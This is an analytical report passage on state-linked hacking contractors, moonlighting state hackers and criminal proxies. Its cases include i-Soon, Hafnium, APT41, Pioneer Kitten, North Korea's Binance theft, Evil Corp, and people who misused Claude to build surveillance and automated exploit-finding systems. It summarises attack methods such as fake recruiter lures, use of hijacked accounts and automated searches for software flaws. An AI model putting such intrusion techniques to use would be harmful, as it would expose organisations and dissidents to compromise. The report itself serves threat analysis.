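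i-Soon charged by results. A ministry paid between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox, and more if it wanted i-Soon to analyse the contents. A firm on these terms has a reason to break into every inbox it thinks it can sell, which an intelligence officer on a salary does not.

i-Soon owned most of the tools and also sold them. It offered software for stealing Outlook and Gmail accounts, a password-cracking platform, and a system that tracked opinion on Twitter and posted from hijacked accounts. Prosecutors allege that police used the Gmail tool in 2018 to get into the account of an employee at a Manhattan newspaper. In May 2017 a police officer helped i-Soon by giving it the administrator's password for the website of a New York newspaper opposed to the Chinese Communist Party. i-Soon also trained police to hack without its help, so some of the skill that an analyst might credit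 to the state came from the company.

The second part of BfV's *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024) describes i-Soon's formal ties to the state. The company held certificates that let it take on classified work, and its college trained more than 3,000 students a year, some of them from state bodies. As a partner of a national vulnerability database, it had to report at least five new software flaws a year, and the database's operator makes such information available to offensive hackers. According to BfV, agencies outsource because they then don't have to recruit specialists, pay for product development or cover their own tracks, and because investigators abroad find it harder to work out who was behind an attack.

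i-Soon was less formidable than all this suggests. In the leaked chats, employees complained of low wages and tough competition, and the firm struggled to find qualified staff or buyers for its data. *China's Covert Capabilities*, by SentinelLABS, the research arm of a US security company, places i-Soon at the bottom of the Chinese contracting market, often working as a subcontractor to better firms.

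### Hacking first and selling later

Police officers chose some of i-Soon's targets. In December 2016 an officer in Chengdu had the company knock the New York newspaper's website offline. The following September, an officer in Shenzhen asked which internet addresses inside China had visited the site, to help find dissidents, and i-Soon sold the police a spreadsheet.

In other cases i-Soon broke in first and looked for a buyer afterwards. In July 2022 its employees got into at least one email account at the New York State Assembly. They offered the stolen emails to several offices of the Ministry of State Security, and tried to interest officers with a message that members of a religious group banned in China had sent to an Assembly representative. Employees also broke into the email server of a large American religious organisation and reached about 200 addresses. When they offered the two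 ministries access, at least one showed interest and gave them further directions.

i-Soon could also supply the same material to more than one client. In February 2017, on police orders, its employees stole email from an executive at a Hong Kong newspaper and passed it to the police. By May they had also given data from the account to the Ministry of State Security. The indictment does not mention whether the police knew.

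A close associate of i-Soon, working outside the firm, broke into mailboxes at the foreign ministries of Taiwan, India and South Korea. Chen Cheng, i-Soon's chief operating officer, sold or tried to sell the access. Prosecutors describe Chen as a former employee by late 2022, when he offered access to the South Korean mailboxes. The associate had already lost that access and never regained it, so Chen had only old samples to show the ministry he was trying to sell to.

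When it announced the charges, the Justice Department said hackers across the industry worked the same way. The ministries sometimes paid for attacks on specific victims, but in "many other cases" the hackers chose victims speculatively and sold to third parties whatever the government did not want. The department also charged two freelancers, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai. Zhou sold data that Yin had stolen, sometimes through i-Soon, and only some of their customers had ties to the Chinese government or military. The FBI's *Beijing Leveraging Freelance Hackers and Information Security Companies to Compromise Computer Networks* (2025) reports that in 2013 Yin told an associate about wanting to "mess with the American military" and hoping to buy a car with the proceeds.

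### The Hafnium contractors

Another contractor, Xu Zewei, worked under much closer supervision. Italian police arrested him in Milan in July 2025, and Italy extradited him to the United States in April 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of taking part in the Hafnium campaign, in which hackers broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers in early 2021. The FBI counted more than 12,700 American organisations compromised in the campaign.

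According to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, Xu worked for a company called Shanghai Powerock Network, but officers of the Ministry of State Security's Shanghai bureau directed his hacking. On 19 February 2020 he told an officer that he had broken into the network of a research university in Texas. Three days later the officer told him to open the mailboxes of specific virologists and immunologists working on COVID-19. Xu later confirmed that he had their contents. During the Exchange campaign, he reported his successes to an officer, who sent him to a second officer for a list of other successful break-ins.

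His co-defendant, Zhang Yu, is a director of a second company, Shanghai Firetech, and remains at large. In October, Greig (2026) reported in *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese 'Hafnium' hacker* that the State Department is offering $10 million for information on Zhang's whereabouts.

Firetech may be able to do more than the Hafnium intrusions revealed. SentinelLABS found that Firetech had filed patents for tools that recover files from Apple computers, extract data from routers and control home networks. No one had publicly linked such tools to Hafnium. The researchers think Firetech probably sells to other regional offices of the ministry, but they found no contracts and accept that nobody may ever have used the tools in an attack. An analyst who judges a contractor only by its work for one client could still underestimate what it can do.

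The state sometimes gives contractors their tools. SentinelLABS cites an earlier US indictment in which another regional office of the ministry passed malware to its contractors. SentinelLABS suggests the Shanghai bureau might likewise have obtained the Exchange flaws itself and given them to Xu and Zhang, though this is speculation.

### Contractors using AI

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes several likely contractors whose accounts the company banned for misusing its Claude models. Anthropic can see what users requested and uploaded, which outside investigators rarely can, but it usually can't see who paid those users. It selected the most notable and novel cases, so they can't be used to estimate how common such contractors are. Anthropic gives each group a code beginning with GTG.

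In Mali, one subscriber used Claude to do most of the engineering for a national surveillance platform, Lakana 360 (GTG-50027). Anthropic states that the platform was for Mali's state intelligence service, but says only that the builder was "likely" an independent consultant based in Bamako. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It can recognise a voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption and match them against the national biometric registry. The consultant had the warrant requirement removed from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. The state supplied access to networks and registries that no private hacker could easily get, and Claude did the work of a team of engineers. Anthropic's ban ended the design work but did not stop the platform, which runs on local models.

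A Chinese-speaking user (GTG-14010) used Claude to track Uyghurs in Syria and to recruit people who might have access to Uyghur units of the Syrian army. The user spoke no Arabic. Claude turned messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels into profiles in Chinese, wrote messages to potential recruits in Syrian dialect, and translated the replies as they came in. Anthropic has "low confidence" that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than part of it. The best evidence that the user was a contractor is that they also wrote bids and brochures for surveillance platforms aimed at government bureaus. The evidence of a link to the state looks stronger, because the user looked for people with relatives in Xinjiang, and only someone working with China's domestic security services could use those relatives as leverage.

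Anthropic is more confident, at "medium", that a contractor ran GTG-14022, a Chinese operation that monitored dissidents and foreign news. The operation used Claude to process between 15 and more than 30 articles a day, score them for political sensitivity and turn them into briefings for officials. Some briefings recommended action that only a government could take, which suggests they were meant for government readers. They are weaker evidence that a private contractor wrote them, since an official could produce the same documents. Years earlier, i-Soon had sold police a tool for following overseas opinion, so there was at least a market for such work.

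S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company, openly sells surveillance. Anthropic found that someone working for it, or on its behalf, used Claude to build a platform that sorted social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, politics and social group. The user also created more than 255 fake accounts. The project's briefings were in formal Arabic and read like government reports, which suggests customers in the Gulf. Anthropic names no customers and gives no confidence level for linking the user to S2T, but the platform closely matches a company brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories found in leaked Colombian military files and described in 2023. Anthropic banned the account in June 2026, while the platform was still a pilot, and found no sign that the later stages in the brochure had reached real targets.

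Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France (GTG-54002). The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts on X commented on them, but few real people seem to have noticed. The agency sometimes rewrote one story in opposite political directions for different audiences, which fits a business serving several clients. Its 318 articles on the Democratic Republic of Congo mostly took the Congolese government's side, but Anthropic could not identify the customers and found no evidence that any government directed the work. LKM may therefore work only for private clients.

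The hardest case to classify is a group of Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha (GTG-10007). At least two were undergraduates in computer and communication engineering. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The group targeted about 50 organisations, including several governments. It took student data from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

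The Changsha group had Claude search for software flaws around the clock. The model took apart security software, proposed weaknesses, wrote attacks and tested them on the group's own copies until one worked. One such process produced more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to a product's maker) in a month. Another 13 AI agents ran on a schedule and collected public material such as military documents and defence reporting, which other software turned into intelligence-style digests. The group's hands-on intrusions all targeted victims in China, so the Southeast Asian records presumably came from its automated attacks.

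The table compares the traits of these contractors with the usual categories. Where the evidence is thin, the entry says so.

| Case | Skill | Resources | Motive | Protection and restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-Soon | Criminal: specialists in hacking for hire | Mostly criminal: income from stolen data and tools. Some state help | Criminal: profit | State: safety at home, with loose control |
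| Xu and Powerock | State: attacks on previously unknown flaws | State: orders and information from the Shanghai bureau | Unclear: pay, loyalty or both | State: safety at home, with close control |
| Changsha group | Between novice and criminal: students, one with industry experience | Novice: no known funder | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mali consultant | Unclear: one person using a model as the engineering team | State: phone networks and registries | Probably criminal: pay | State: the client is an intelligence service |
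| Syria operation | Novice: no Arabic | Unclear: separate tools for bulk collection | Mixed: state aims and commercial bids | Probably state |
| News monitoring operation | State: writes like a government analyst | Unclear: probably government clients | Probably criminal: pay | Probably state |
| S2T | State: population surveillance | Criminal: income from sales | Criminal: profit | Unknown |
| LKM | None fits: advertising and publishing | Criminal: fees from clients | Criminal: profit | None known |

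"Criminal" is an awkward label for some of these entries. S2T and LKM are companies that can also have lawful customers, and the Mali consultant worked for the government. The profit motive is classed as "criminal" only because the usual three categories don't include businesses.

### Three ways to classify the Changsha group

The Changsha group seems closer to the half-trained attackers whom most uplift trials leave out than to novices. An intern who can get an interview for an offensive hacking job is not a beginner, and the group had its own laboratory copies of security products and knew which flaws were worth looking for. An analyst could still reasonably call the group novices. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) described it as two undergraduates running an automated exploit foundry, though Anthropic says only that two of the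 operators were undergraduates. On this view, most of the group's ability came from Claude, so it should achieve little without a capable model, and a trial with beginners should give a fair idea of how much the model helped.

The group stole personal data and built up a private stock of attacks, both of which can be sold, so its members could be classed as criminals. But criminals would probably demand ransoms or sell the stolen records, and Anthropic mentions no extortion or sales. They would probably also have few victims in China, since gangs tend to avoid countries whose police can easily reach them, yet the group did its hands-on hacking only there.

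Anthropic calls the case an espionage operation, and the group's interest in foreign governments and military documents is consistent with working for a state. If it did, we should expect a client who sets its tasks, protection from the police, and patient work inside foreign networks once the automated attacks found a way in. Other state hackers would probably also get any new flaws the group found. But Anthropic names no client. The hands-on hacking again fits badly, because it concentrated on Chinese companies, and a foreign intelligence operation has little obvious reason to do that.

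Perhaps the members were trying to become contractors. BfV found that i-Soon recruited through universities and hacking competitions, so students who had found new flaws and completed some intrusions would have had work to show an employer. That would explain the job interviews, the wide range of targets and the professional-looking digests. This is a guess, as no buyer is known. If it's right, the group's next target would depend mostly on who made an offer, and none of the three labels would have led an analyst to expect that.

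### The state by another name

A sceptic could argue that contractors need no special treatment because they are effectively part of the state. Prosecutors allege that i-Soon worked at the direction of the two ministries and in close coordination with them. Some contractors are front companies. SentinelLABS gives the example of Wuhan Xiao Rui Zhi, which the Ministry of State Security's Hubei department set up in 2010 to run its operations. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, calls Xu's employer, Powerock, a likely front company too. Whether or not it was one, an analyst who treated Xu as part of the Shanghai bureau would have predicted his targets well, because the bureau's officers chose them.

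The objection works less well for speculative hacking. When an agency picks a target, an official can weigh the value of the information against the diplomatic damage of getting caught. i-Soon's employees took emails from the New York State Assembly before they had a buyer, so a ministry that thought the target too risky could have refused the data only after the break-in. The employees chose material they thought a ministry would want, so Chinese state interests still help predict the kinds of victims they picked, but are a poor guide to the number. The Justice Department says that speculative hacking led to more victims and left more systems open to other attackers.

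Evidence of resale is more mixed. BfV describes a chat in which i-Soon had offered an extract of data about NATO's secretary general to clients, who weren't interested. The firm was clearly free to offer its surplus data to clients. But the indictment of i-Soon's staff identifies no private buyer of stolen data, and most of the sales it describes were to the two ministries, so a sceptic could fairly say that the state was nearly i-Soon's whole market. The case for resale outside the state rests more on Yin and Zhou, and on the Justice Department's general account of the industry, which doesn't estimate how much data went to other buyers.

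But that market had dozens of buyers. An officer in Chengdu could know his own orders but not what i-Soon was doing for Shanghai. A threat model that assumes one state with one budget and one set of priorities would miss this. It would fit S2T even less well if the company sells to several governments. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul company in Anthropic's report, built a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections and tried to win a contract from Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. An assessment of such a firm also has to consider who might hire it next.

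Supervision varied even more. Xu reported to his officers within days, but BfV concluded from the leak that i-Soon worked in an unregulated market where individuals could apparently act without control. The firm seems to have bought stolen logins on the black market, and its staff discussed the rising price of access to FBI networks. In May 2018 Liang Guodong, by then a former employee, sent phishing emails to about 63 accounts at the US Commerce Department and its trade agency. The indictment does not name anyone who ordered that attack. According to BfV, one of the Chinese government's first steps after the leak was to make data about government contracts a state secret. Secrecy may prevent another embarrassment, but it does little to stop a contractor from choosing its own targets.

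The sceptic is therefore right about front companies and nearly right about Xu, but wrong about much of what i-Soon and the freelancers did. The evidence on the suspected contractors in Anthropic's report is often too thin to show whether the sceptic is right about them. The daily briefings in the news monitoring operation look like work a client ordered. The Syria operation may have been a commission, or a vendor's attempt to impress the bureaus it was bidding to. Until someone finds the client's instructions, an analyst can't tell whether an order from Beijing would have stopped the Syria operation.

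## State hackers who steal for money

When a government hacker steals money, the victim usually can't tell whether the hacker is moonlighting and will keep it, or is stealing because the government wants the revenue. An analyst needs to separate the two because they stop for different reasons. A government can call off thefts it ordered but not thefts it doesn't know about, and a moonlighter may stop for fear that their superiors will find out.

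The best-documented cases of suspected moonlighting by state hackers involve a Chinese group called APT41, an Iranian group called Pioneer Kitten, and an unidentified attacker who combined Chinese espionage tools with RA World, ransomware that locks victims' files until they pay. Investigators inferred a private motive from when the hackers worked, whom they attacked, which tools they used and where the money went.

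### Signs of a private motive

APT41 has spied on healthcare, technology and telecoms companies for the Chinese state while also stealing from video game companies. *APT41, A Dual Espionage and Cyber Crime Operation*, a 2019 study by FireEye (later renamed Mandiant), found that the group kept different hours for the two activities. It was most active inside game companies between 6 p.m. and 7 a.m. Chinese time, and inside other targets between 2 p.m. and 10 p.m. Years earlier, one of the people FireEye linked to the group had advertised as a hacker for hire, listing online hours of 4 p.m. to 6 a.m.

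These hours are only weak evidence that the crime was a second job. The espionage and criminal hours overlap, FireEye pooled them over several years, and the group built some of its criminal malware during its espionage hours. Most of the game companies were in East and Southeast Asia, where night falls at about the same time as in China, so the hackers may have preferred to work while their victims slept.

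The choice of targets is a better clue. APT41's spying moved from one industry to another, as we'd expect if someone kept giving it new assignments, while its interest in games hardly changed. But the game intrusions were also useful to the state, and an intelligence officer who knew about the thefts could have regarded them as training. The group stole digital certificates, which vouch that a program comes from its stated maker, and used them to disguise malware. It also learned to insert malicious code into games before their release, and later did the same to business software to reach selected victims.

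The target stands out more in the RA World case. Symantec's *China-linked Espionage Tools Used in Ransomware Attacks* describes an attacker who broke into a southeastern European foreign ministry in July 2024 and went after three more governments and a telecoms operator over the next six months. In November, an attacker used the same tools against a medium-sized software company in South Asia, stealing data, encrypting computers and demanding $2 million, or $1 million if the company paid within three days. The tools included PlugX, a program for secretly controlling a computer, in a version that Symantec associates only with Chinese espionage.

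Symantec doubted that the Chinese state wanted the money, because its espionage groups had no record of funding themselves this way. The ransomware seems unlikely to have been a decoy, because it did little to hide the espionage tools, the company had no strategic value, and the attacker spent time corresponding with the victim about payment. Symantec concluded that someone, possibly one person, was probably making money on the side with their employer's toolkit. The tools may also have reached someone else, since Chinese espionage groups often share them. Symantec notes a possible link to Bronze Starlight, a China-based group with a history of ransomware. A ransomware specialist who borrowed the toolkit would be a criminal using state tools, so this would not be a case of a state hacker with a side job.

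FireEye concluded from similar evidence, with moderate confidence, that APT41's members were contractors. The group had used secret espionage malware in its thefts for years, and state employees would be less likely to risk this because their superiors might notice and punish them. FireEye also allowed that the members might be full-time state hackers earning extra income.

Money is the most direct evidence when investigators can follow it. FireEye found that APT41 created tens of millions of dollars' worth of a game's currency in under three hours and spread it across more than 1,000 accounts, but could only presume that the group sold it. In the US Department of Justice's 2020 announcement, *Seven International Cyber Defendants, Including “Apt41” Actors, Charged*, prosecutors alleged that group members Zhang Haoran and Tan Dailin hacked game companies and sold digital items with the help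 of two Malaysian businessmen. The pair also allegedly used their access to disrupt rival fraudsters, which is hard to explain as espionage. Prosecutors charged three other men with hacking over 100 victims and attacking an anti-poverty charity with ransomware. All five Chinese defendants were fugitives in China when the department announced the charges, which remain allegations.

Money isn't always the main aim of attackers who demand a ransom. In the 2020 Pay2Key campaign, Pioneer Kitten leaked stolen data and tagged victims and news organisations on social media, as extortionists do to force payment, but the FBI believes the aim was to undermine Israel's cyber security. In a 2025 attack with Fog ransomware, Symantec's analysts leaned towards the opposite of their conclusion about RA World. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal Use of Uncommon Tools by Fog Ransomware* reports that they thought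 espionage might be the main purpose, with ransomware as a cover and a second source of income.

Evidence that hackers hid their earnings from their own government would be more persuasive. US agencies think Pioneer Kitten did this. FBI, CISA and DC3's *Iran-based Cyber Actors Enabling Ransomware Attacks on US Organizations* (2024) describes how the group broke into American schools, local governments, hospitals and financial institutions. It first sold access to victims' networks on criminal marketplaces, then worked directly with three ransomware operations, helping to lock networks and plan the extortion in return for a share of the ransom. It hid its Iranian base from these partners. It also stole sensitive data from organisations in Israel and Azerbaijan, which would interest the Iranian government but not a ransomware gang.

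According to the advisory, the Iranian government probably did not approve the ransomware, because the hackers had expressed concern about government monitoring of their cryptocurrency. The agencies don't specify which government the hackers meant. If the hackers were worried about American investigators, their concern isn't evidence of whether Tehran approved. Attacks on American schools and hospitals might also suit Iran, so the choice of victims doesn't show whether the government approved either.

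The motive is clearer for another Iranian, known as hidehacker. *Melding of State and Criminal Threat Actor Motivation* (2025), an overview by Health-ISAC, a security group for the health sector, reports that in 2020 hidehacker worked for a state hacking group by day and as a criminal by night because the government salary was too low. Hidehacker also sold information from the government work.

Some of APT41's members may have had less to hide from their government. At the US Department of Justice's *National Security Division Press Conference* (2020), officials said that one defendant had boasted of being "very close" to China's Ministry of State Security and of having protection "unless something very big happens". An FBI official said the game thefts had the Chinese government's tacit approval. The hacker may have been showing off, and the official did not explain how the FBI knew. But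 if both were right, the government knew about the thefts and tolerated them. Health-ISAC points out that moonlighting can lower a government's costs by supplementing its hackers' pay. A state that knowingly allows this treats its own staff much as some states treat useful criminals.

### North Korea's thefts

North Korea's hackers steal so much money that an employee could hardly hide it from the government. On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, which it also blames for stealing $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025. North Korea denies the Binance theft. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, attributes more than $13 billion in losses since 2021 to suspected North Korean hacks, and almost 90 per cent of the losses from crypto hacks in 2026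 to the North Korean government (cited in Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that US authorities believe TraderTraitor steals to raise revenue for the North Korean regime, and that stolen cryptocurrency is a major source of funding for its weapons programmes. The public can trace the coins more easily than it can find out who spends the proceeds. The motive is plausible, though, because North Korea has few legitimate sources of revenue. A government already under heavy sanctions also has less to lose from getting caught than one that depends on foreign trade.

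Some of the money goes to ordinary criminals. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers for the security company DTEX, told Greig's publication that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk that the funds will be frozen. That risk was substantial, since about $2.85 billion of the Binance haul had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November.

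*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's account of the attack, which took five months to prepare. In June, an engineer on the team that manages Binance's wallets downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September, the attackers posed as recruiters from an invented company and approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, including a video call with a fake chief executive, they sent a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, they used that engineer's computer to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers, and emptied five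 wallets of one currency within four minutes.

Five months would fit RAND's OC3 tier, which covers crime syndicates. The attackers may have had far more staff and money than that tier assumes, but a patient criminal gang could have followed the same steps. An analyst who looked only at the method could easily have mistaken the attack for ordinary crime.

Some North Korean hackers steal to fund their own operations rather than the general state budget. According to Health-ISAC, Kimsuky mainly collects intelligence but also steals cryptocurrency for this purpose. Its motive for these thefts is financial, but they are not private theft.

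North Korea also raises money through thousands of remote IT workers who have taken jobs at large Western companies under false identities. Talos, Cisco's threat research arm, estimates that this brings in billions of dollars a year. The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) reports that suspected North Korean workers have also appeared in healthcare, sales and marketing. In February 2026 an investigation flagged three employees of an Australian healthcare company as North Koreans posing as Chinese. Recorded Future linked one set of operators to applications at over 1,100 companies between late 2024 and early 2025.

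According to the security company Huntress, these workers often do the job they were hired to do. An employer may therefore see only a competent employee, hired under a false name, unless the worker steals data or tries extortion. The workers also have private reasons to take part. Health-ISAC reports that they work long hours for little money and send most of their pay to the state, but often have no other way to feed their families.

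### What AI contributed

The AI tool reportedly used in the Binance theft was the company's own. The attackers used it together with the second engineer's computer to take over the wallet developers' systems. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that this was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. The fake interviews fit this view, since The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) calls them a well-known technique, and Talos reports that North Korean hackers used fake recruiters in 2025.

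The attackers may still have used a model of their own to find victims or write malware. Binance's chief executive said they destroyed tools and traces as they went, so the lack of evidence doesn't rule this out. But the known use of AI showed that a thief who hijacked an employee's computer could use the company's AI tool to steal, and testing how well a new model can hack would not reveal that weakness.

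The laundering involved about 40,000 transactions across some 12,000 wallets. Its speed suggested an AI agent, but Tom Robinson, a co-founder of the tracing company Elliptic, thought ordinary automation with human oversight was more likely. If Barnhart is right that the hackers hand their loot to launderers, the automation may have belonged to the launderers.

Other claims about AI are weaker. *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told the Oxford Union that AI was helping attackers, but Zhao has an interest in presenting Binance's loss as part of an industry-wide problem. In *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, Roberts (2026) only predicts that AI will soon amplify such thefts.

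AI has a more direct role in job fraud. Talos reports that the IT workers used AI-generated profiles alongside stolen identities. The profiles probably help them apply to more companies, though Talos doesn't estimate how many jobs they would have got without AI. The three main moonlighting cases provide little evidence about AI, because the APT41 charges predate today's models and the published accounts of Pioneer Kitten and RA World describe no AI use.

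### What moonlighting changes

State hackers who moonlight for money look for victims who will pay, rather than victims who hold information an intelligence agency wants. They can therefore use state-grade skill and access against a school, a charity or a medium-sized software company that no intelligence officer would have asked them to attack. The state's political caution doesn't protect these victims, because the hackers don't ask the state for permission.

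Moonlighting can also raise the number of attacks, because a thief can keep attacking companies for as long as it is profitable, while an agency may need only one way into a particular ministry. The FBI thinks a significant share of Pioneer Kitten's operations against American organisations were meant to gain access for ransomware. An analyst who estimated how often the group would attempt attacks from Iran's intelligence needs alone would have missed those operations.

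Capable models could make this kind of side job easier. A moonlighter may have to work alone and has limited free time. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, experienced people who worked alone with an AI agent did much better over eight hours, about one night's work, than those without one. An agent might also let a moonlighter work without the employer's secret malware. Investigators connected the RA World extortion to espionage because of such malware, so similar cases would be harder to spot without it.

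Moonlighters have reasons to hold back. The APT41 defendant expected protection only up to a point, and a theft that caused an international crisis might have gone past it. A hacker whose government doesn't know about the side job has even more to fear from attention. These fears probably discourage spectacular attacks more than small ones, since ministers may never hear about a series of modest ransoms.

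Rules against domestic targets also restrain some of these hackers. The APT41 defendant and his associates agreed not to "touch domestic stuff anymore", which suggests they had hacked domestic targets before. Such a rule protects companies in China but may push thieves towards victims elsewhere.

The profit motive is the most important limit for the disasters AI companies worry about most. A pandemic brings in no ransom and would certainly count as something very big, so an analyst has little reason to expect a moonlighting hacker to try to cause one. But the profit motive doesn't prevent all serious harm, because locking a hospital's computers can endanger patients even when the attacker only wants money. A moonlighter who sells access also loses control over how it is used. Pioneer Kitten offered buyers full control of some networks, and a buyer could have had a very different motive.

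Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how common moonlighting is among state hackers. In 2019, FireEye considered APT41 the only Chinese group it tracked that used espionage malware for apparently private crime. In its review of 2025, Talos reported more overlap than ever between state-sponsored and financially motivated activity, and thought some state hackers had probably worked for personal profit. It did not say how many cases there were, and it also described criminals selling stolen information to spies, which can produce the same overlap.

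The known cases are probably a poor sample. A moonlighter who uses common criminal tools looks like any other criminal, so investigators mostly notice those who reuse tools from work. Investigators can also mistake a state operation with a fake ransom demand for private theft. The best-documented cases all began before 2026, so they can't show whether the latest AI agents have made moonlighting more common.

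## Criminals, activists and paramilitaries used as state proxies

Unlike a moonlighting state hacker, a proxy starts outside the state, usually with its own reasons to attack. Governments used proxies before the web existed. In 1986 German hackers searched thousands of American computer files and sold what they found to the KGB, the Soviet security agency. Maurer suggests in *Cyber Mercenaries* that the history of cyber conflict arguably began with them.

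A government can give a proxy money, targets, tools or protection from the police. Money and tools make the group more capable, targets change who gets hurt, and protection removes a reason to hold back, so these kinds of support affect different parts of a threat model. An analyst also needs to know what the group would have done without this support.

### From toleration to command

After an attack, investigators usually try to find the computer or person that launched it. *Beyond Attribution* (Healey, 2012) argued that policymakers often benefit more from knowing which government to blame, and that this is easier to work out. It proposed a ten-step spectrum of state responsibility.

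| Healey's step | What the government does |
|---|---|
| State-prohibited | Helps to stop the attack |
| State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Tries to stop the attack but can't |
| State-ignored | Knows about the attack and does nothing |
| State-encouraged | Encourages the attackers, who stay in control |
| State-shaped | Gives the attackers some support, but they stay in control |
| State-coordinated | Coordinates the attackers, for example by suggesting targets or timing |
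| State-ordered | Directs outsiders to attack on its behalf |
| State-rogue-conducted | Loses control of some of its own hackers, who attack without orders |
| State-executed | Attacks with its own forces |
| State-integrated | Attacks with its own forces and outsiders together |

Moonlighters fit best under "state-rogue-conducted". Most proxies fall somewhere between "state-ignored" and "state-ordered".

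Maurer divides that middle range into three relationships. In *delegation*, the state gives a proxy a task and controls it closely. In *orchestration*, the state supports a group that already shares its goals, with looser control. In *sanctioning*, the state knowingly tolerates what a group does but doesn't actively help it. *Projecting Power* (Mannan, 2020), a review of Maurer's book, lists American military contractors as the main example of delegation, Iran's Revolutionary Guards and the politically motivated hackers they recruited as that of orchestration, and Russia as that of sanctioning. In 2007, for instance, the Russian government tolerated a pro-Russian youth movement's attacks that took Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites offline.

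Neither scheme measures skill. A state may command amateurs and merely tolerate experts, so an analyst has to rate ability separately.

A group's place on these scales can also change. *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* (Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash, 2026) maps Russia's proxies in the war on Ukraine and finds that some moved between categories from one operation to the next, or belonged to several at once. One group, From Russia With Love, attacked Ukrainian defence-linked organisations with ransomware to disrupt them rather than to collect ransoms, though an analyst who saw only the malware would have taken it for a criminal gang.

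### The patron's problem

Governments have good reasons to use proxies. Many governments are short of skilled hackers, and people outside government often had the skills first. A proxy is cheaper than a military operation, and the government using it can deny involvement. Mannan adds that hackers on good terms with a government are less likely to attack its agencies.

The patron gives up some control in return. A proxy has its own aims, may take risks the patron would not, and usually knows more about its own operations than the patron does. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Can States Calculate the Risks of Using Cyber Proxies?* (2016), Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan warn that a proxy may turn the tools it receives against the government that supplied them, or that a proxy with more extreme aims than its patron may exceed its instructions and escalate a crisis the patron wanted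 to contain.

A proxy can rebel against the state that sponsors it. Russia armed and paid Wagner, a mercenary company, to fight in Ukraine, but in June 2023 Wagner's troops seized a military headquarters in the Russian city of Rostov-on-Don and drove towards Moscow before turning back.

Patrons can screen their proxies, monitor them and make them compete with each other. US Cyber Command has some contractors work in the same building as its own staff. North Korea ran hackers through a trading company called Chosun Expo, where a political attaché monitored the employees. But close supervision makes the patron's involvement harder to deny, because investigators may find the payments, messages and supervisors. A patron that keeps its distance may not learn about an attack until it is in the news.

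### Yahoo and Evil Corp

The Yahoo case involved two criminal hackers who got different things from the same officers of the FSB, Russia's security service. According to the indictment, Alexsey Belan got protection. Instead of detaining him under an international police notice, two officers used him to break into Yahoo and gave him information about how the FSB investigates hackers, which could help him avoid capture abroad. Belan also used the break-in for his own profit, looking for gift cards and taking contacts from more than 30 million accounts for a spam campaign.

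The other hacker, Karim Baratov, lived in Canada. The officers sent him the addresses of mailboxes they wanted to access at other email providers and paid him for those he broke into. He was closer to a contractor, and the FSB could not protect him. Canadian police arrested him in March 2017, and he later pleaded guilty in the United States.

Evil Corp, a Russian gang known for bank fraud and ransomware, had a longer relationship with the state. The US Treasury alleged in 2019 that the gang's leader, Maksim Yakubets, also worked for the FSB. In a 2021 statement quoted by Health-ISAC, the Treasury accused the FSB of cultivating and co-opting criminal hackers, including Evil Corp, and so enabling their ransomware and phishing. Britain's National Crime Agency reported in 2024 that Russian intelligence had given the gang espionage tasks against NATO members before 2019, and that Yakubets' father-in-law,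 a former FSB officer, later used his influence to protect it. If so, the state gave the gang some targets and a lot of protection, while the gang kept its own malware, commercial victims and income. This evidence comes from government statements and has not been tested at trial.

Most Russian gangs seem to have a looser understanding with the authorities, in which they leave Russian businesses alone and help the intelligence services when asked. A recruitment advertisement for the Qilin gang, for example, ruled out targets in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of mostly former Soviet countries. The security company Intel 471 attributes these relationships to institutionalised corruption, in which officials can use raids and audits to coerce hackers into paying protection money or taking part in state operations.

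Criminals can also supply tools to the state. Around the time of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the Russian military hacking group Sandworm used malware from criminal suppliers. Google described such tools as disposable because they have no immediate link to the group's earlier operations, and the state loses nothing it developed itself if they are discovered. According to the US Justice Department, the criminals behind the DanaBot malware offered a separate version for espionage that sent stolen data to Russia. Analysts who judge a Russian intelligence service only by the tools its own staff write would miss these suppliers.

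### CARR and NoName

Two pro-Russian groups present themselves as patriotic volunteers. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against Victoria Dubranova, a Ukrainian, for her alleged part in both. She pleaded not guilty.

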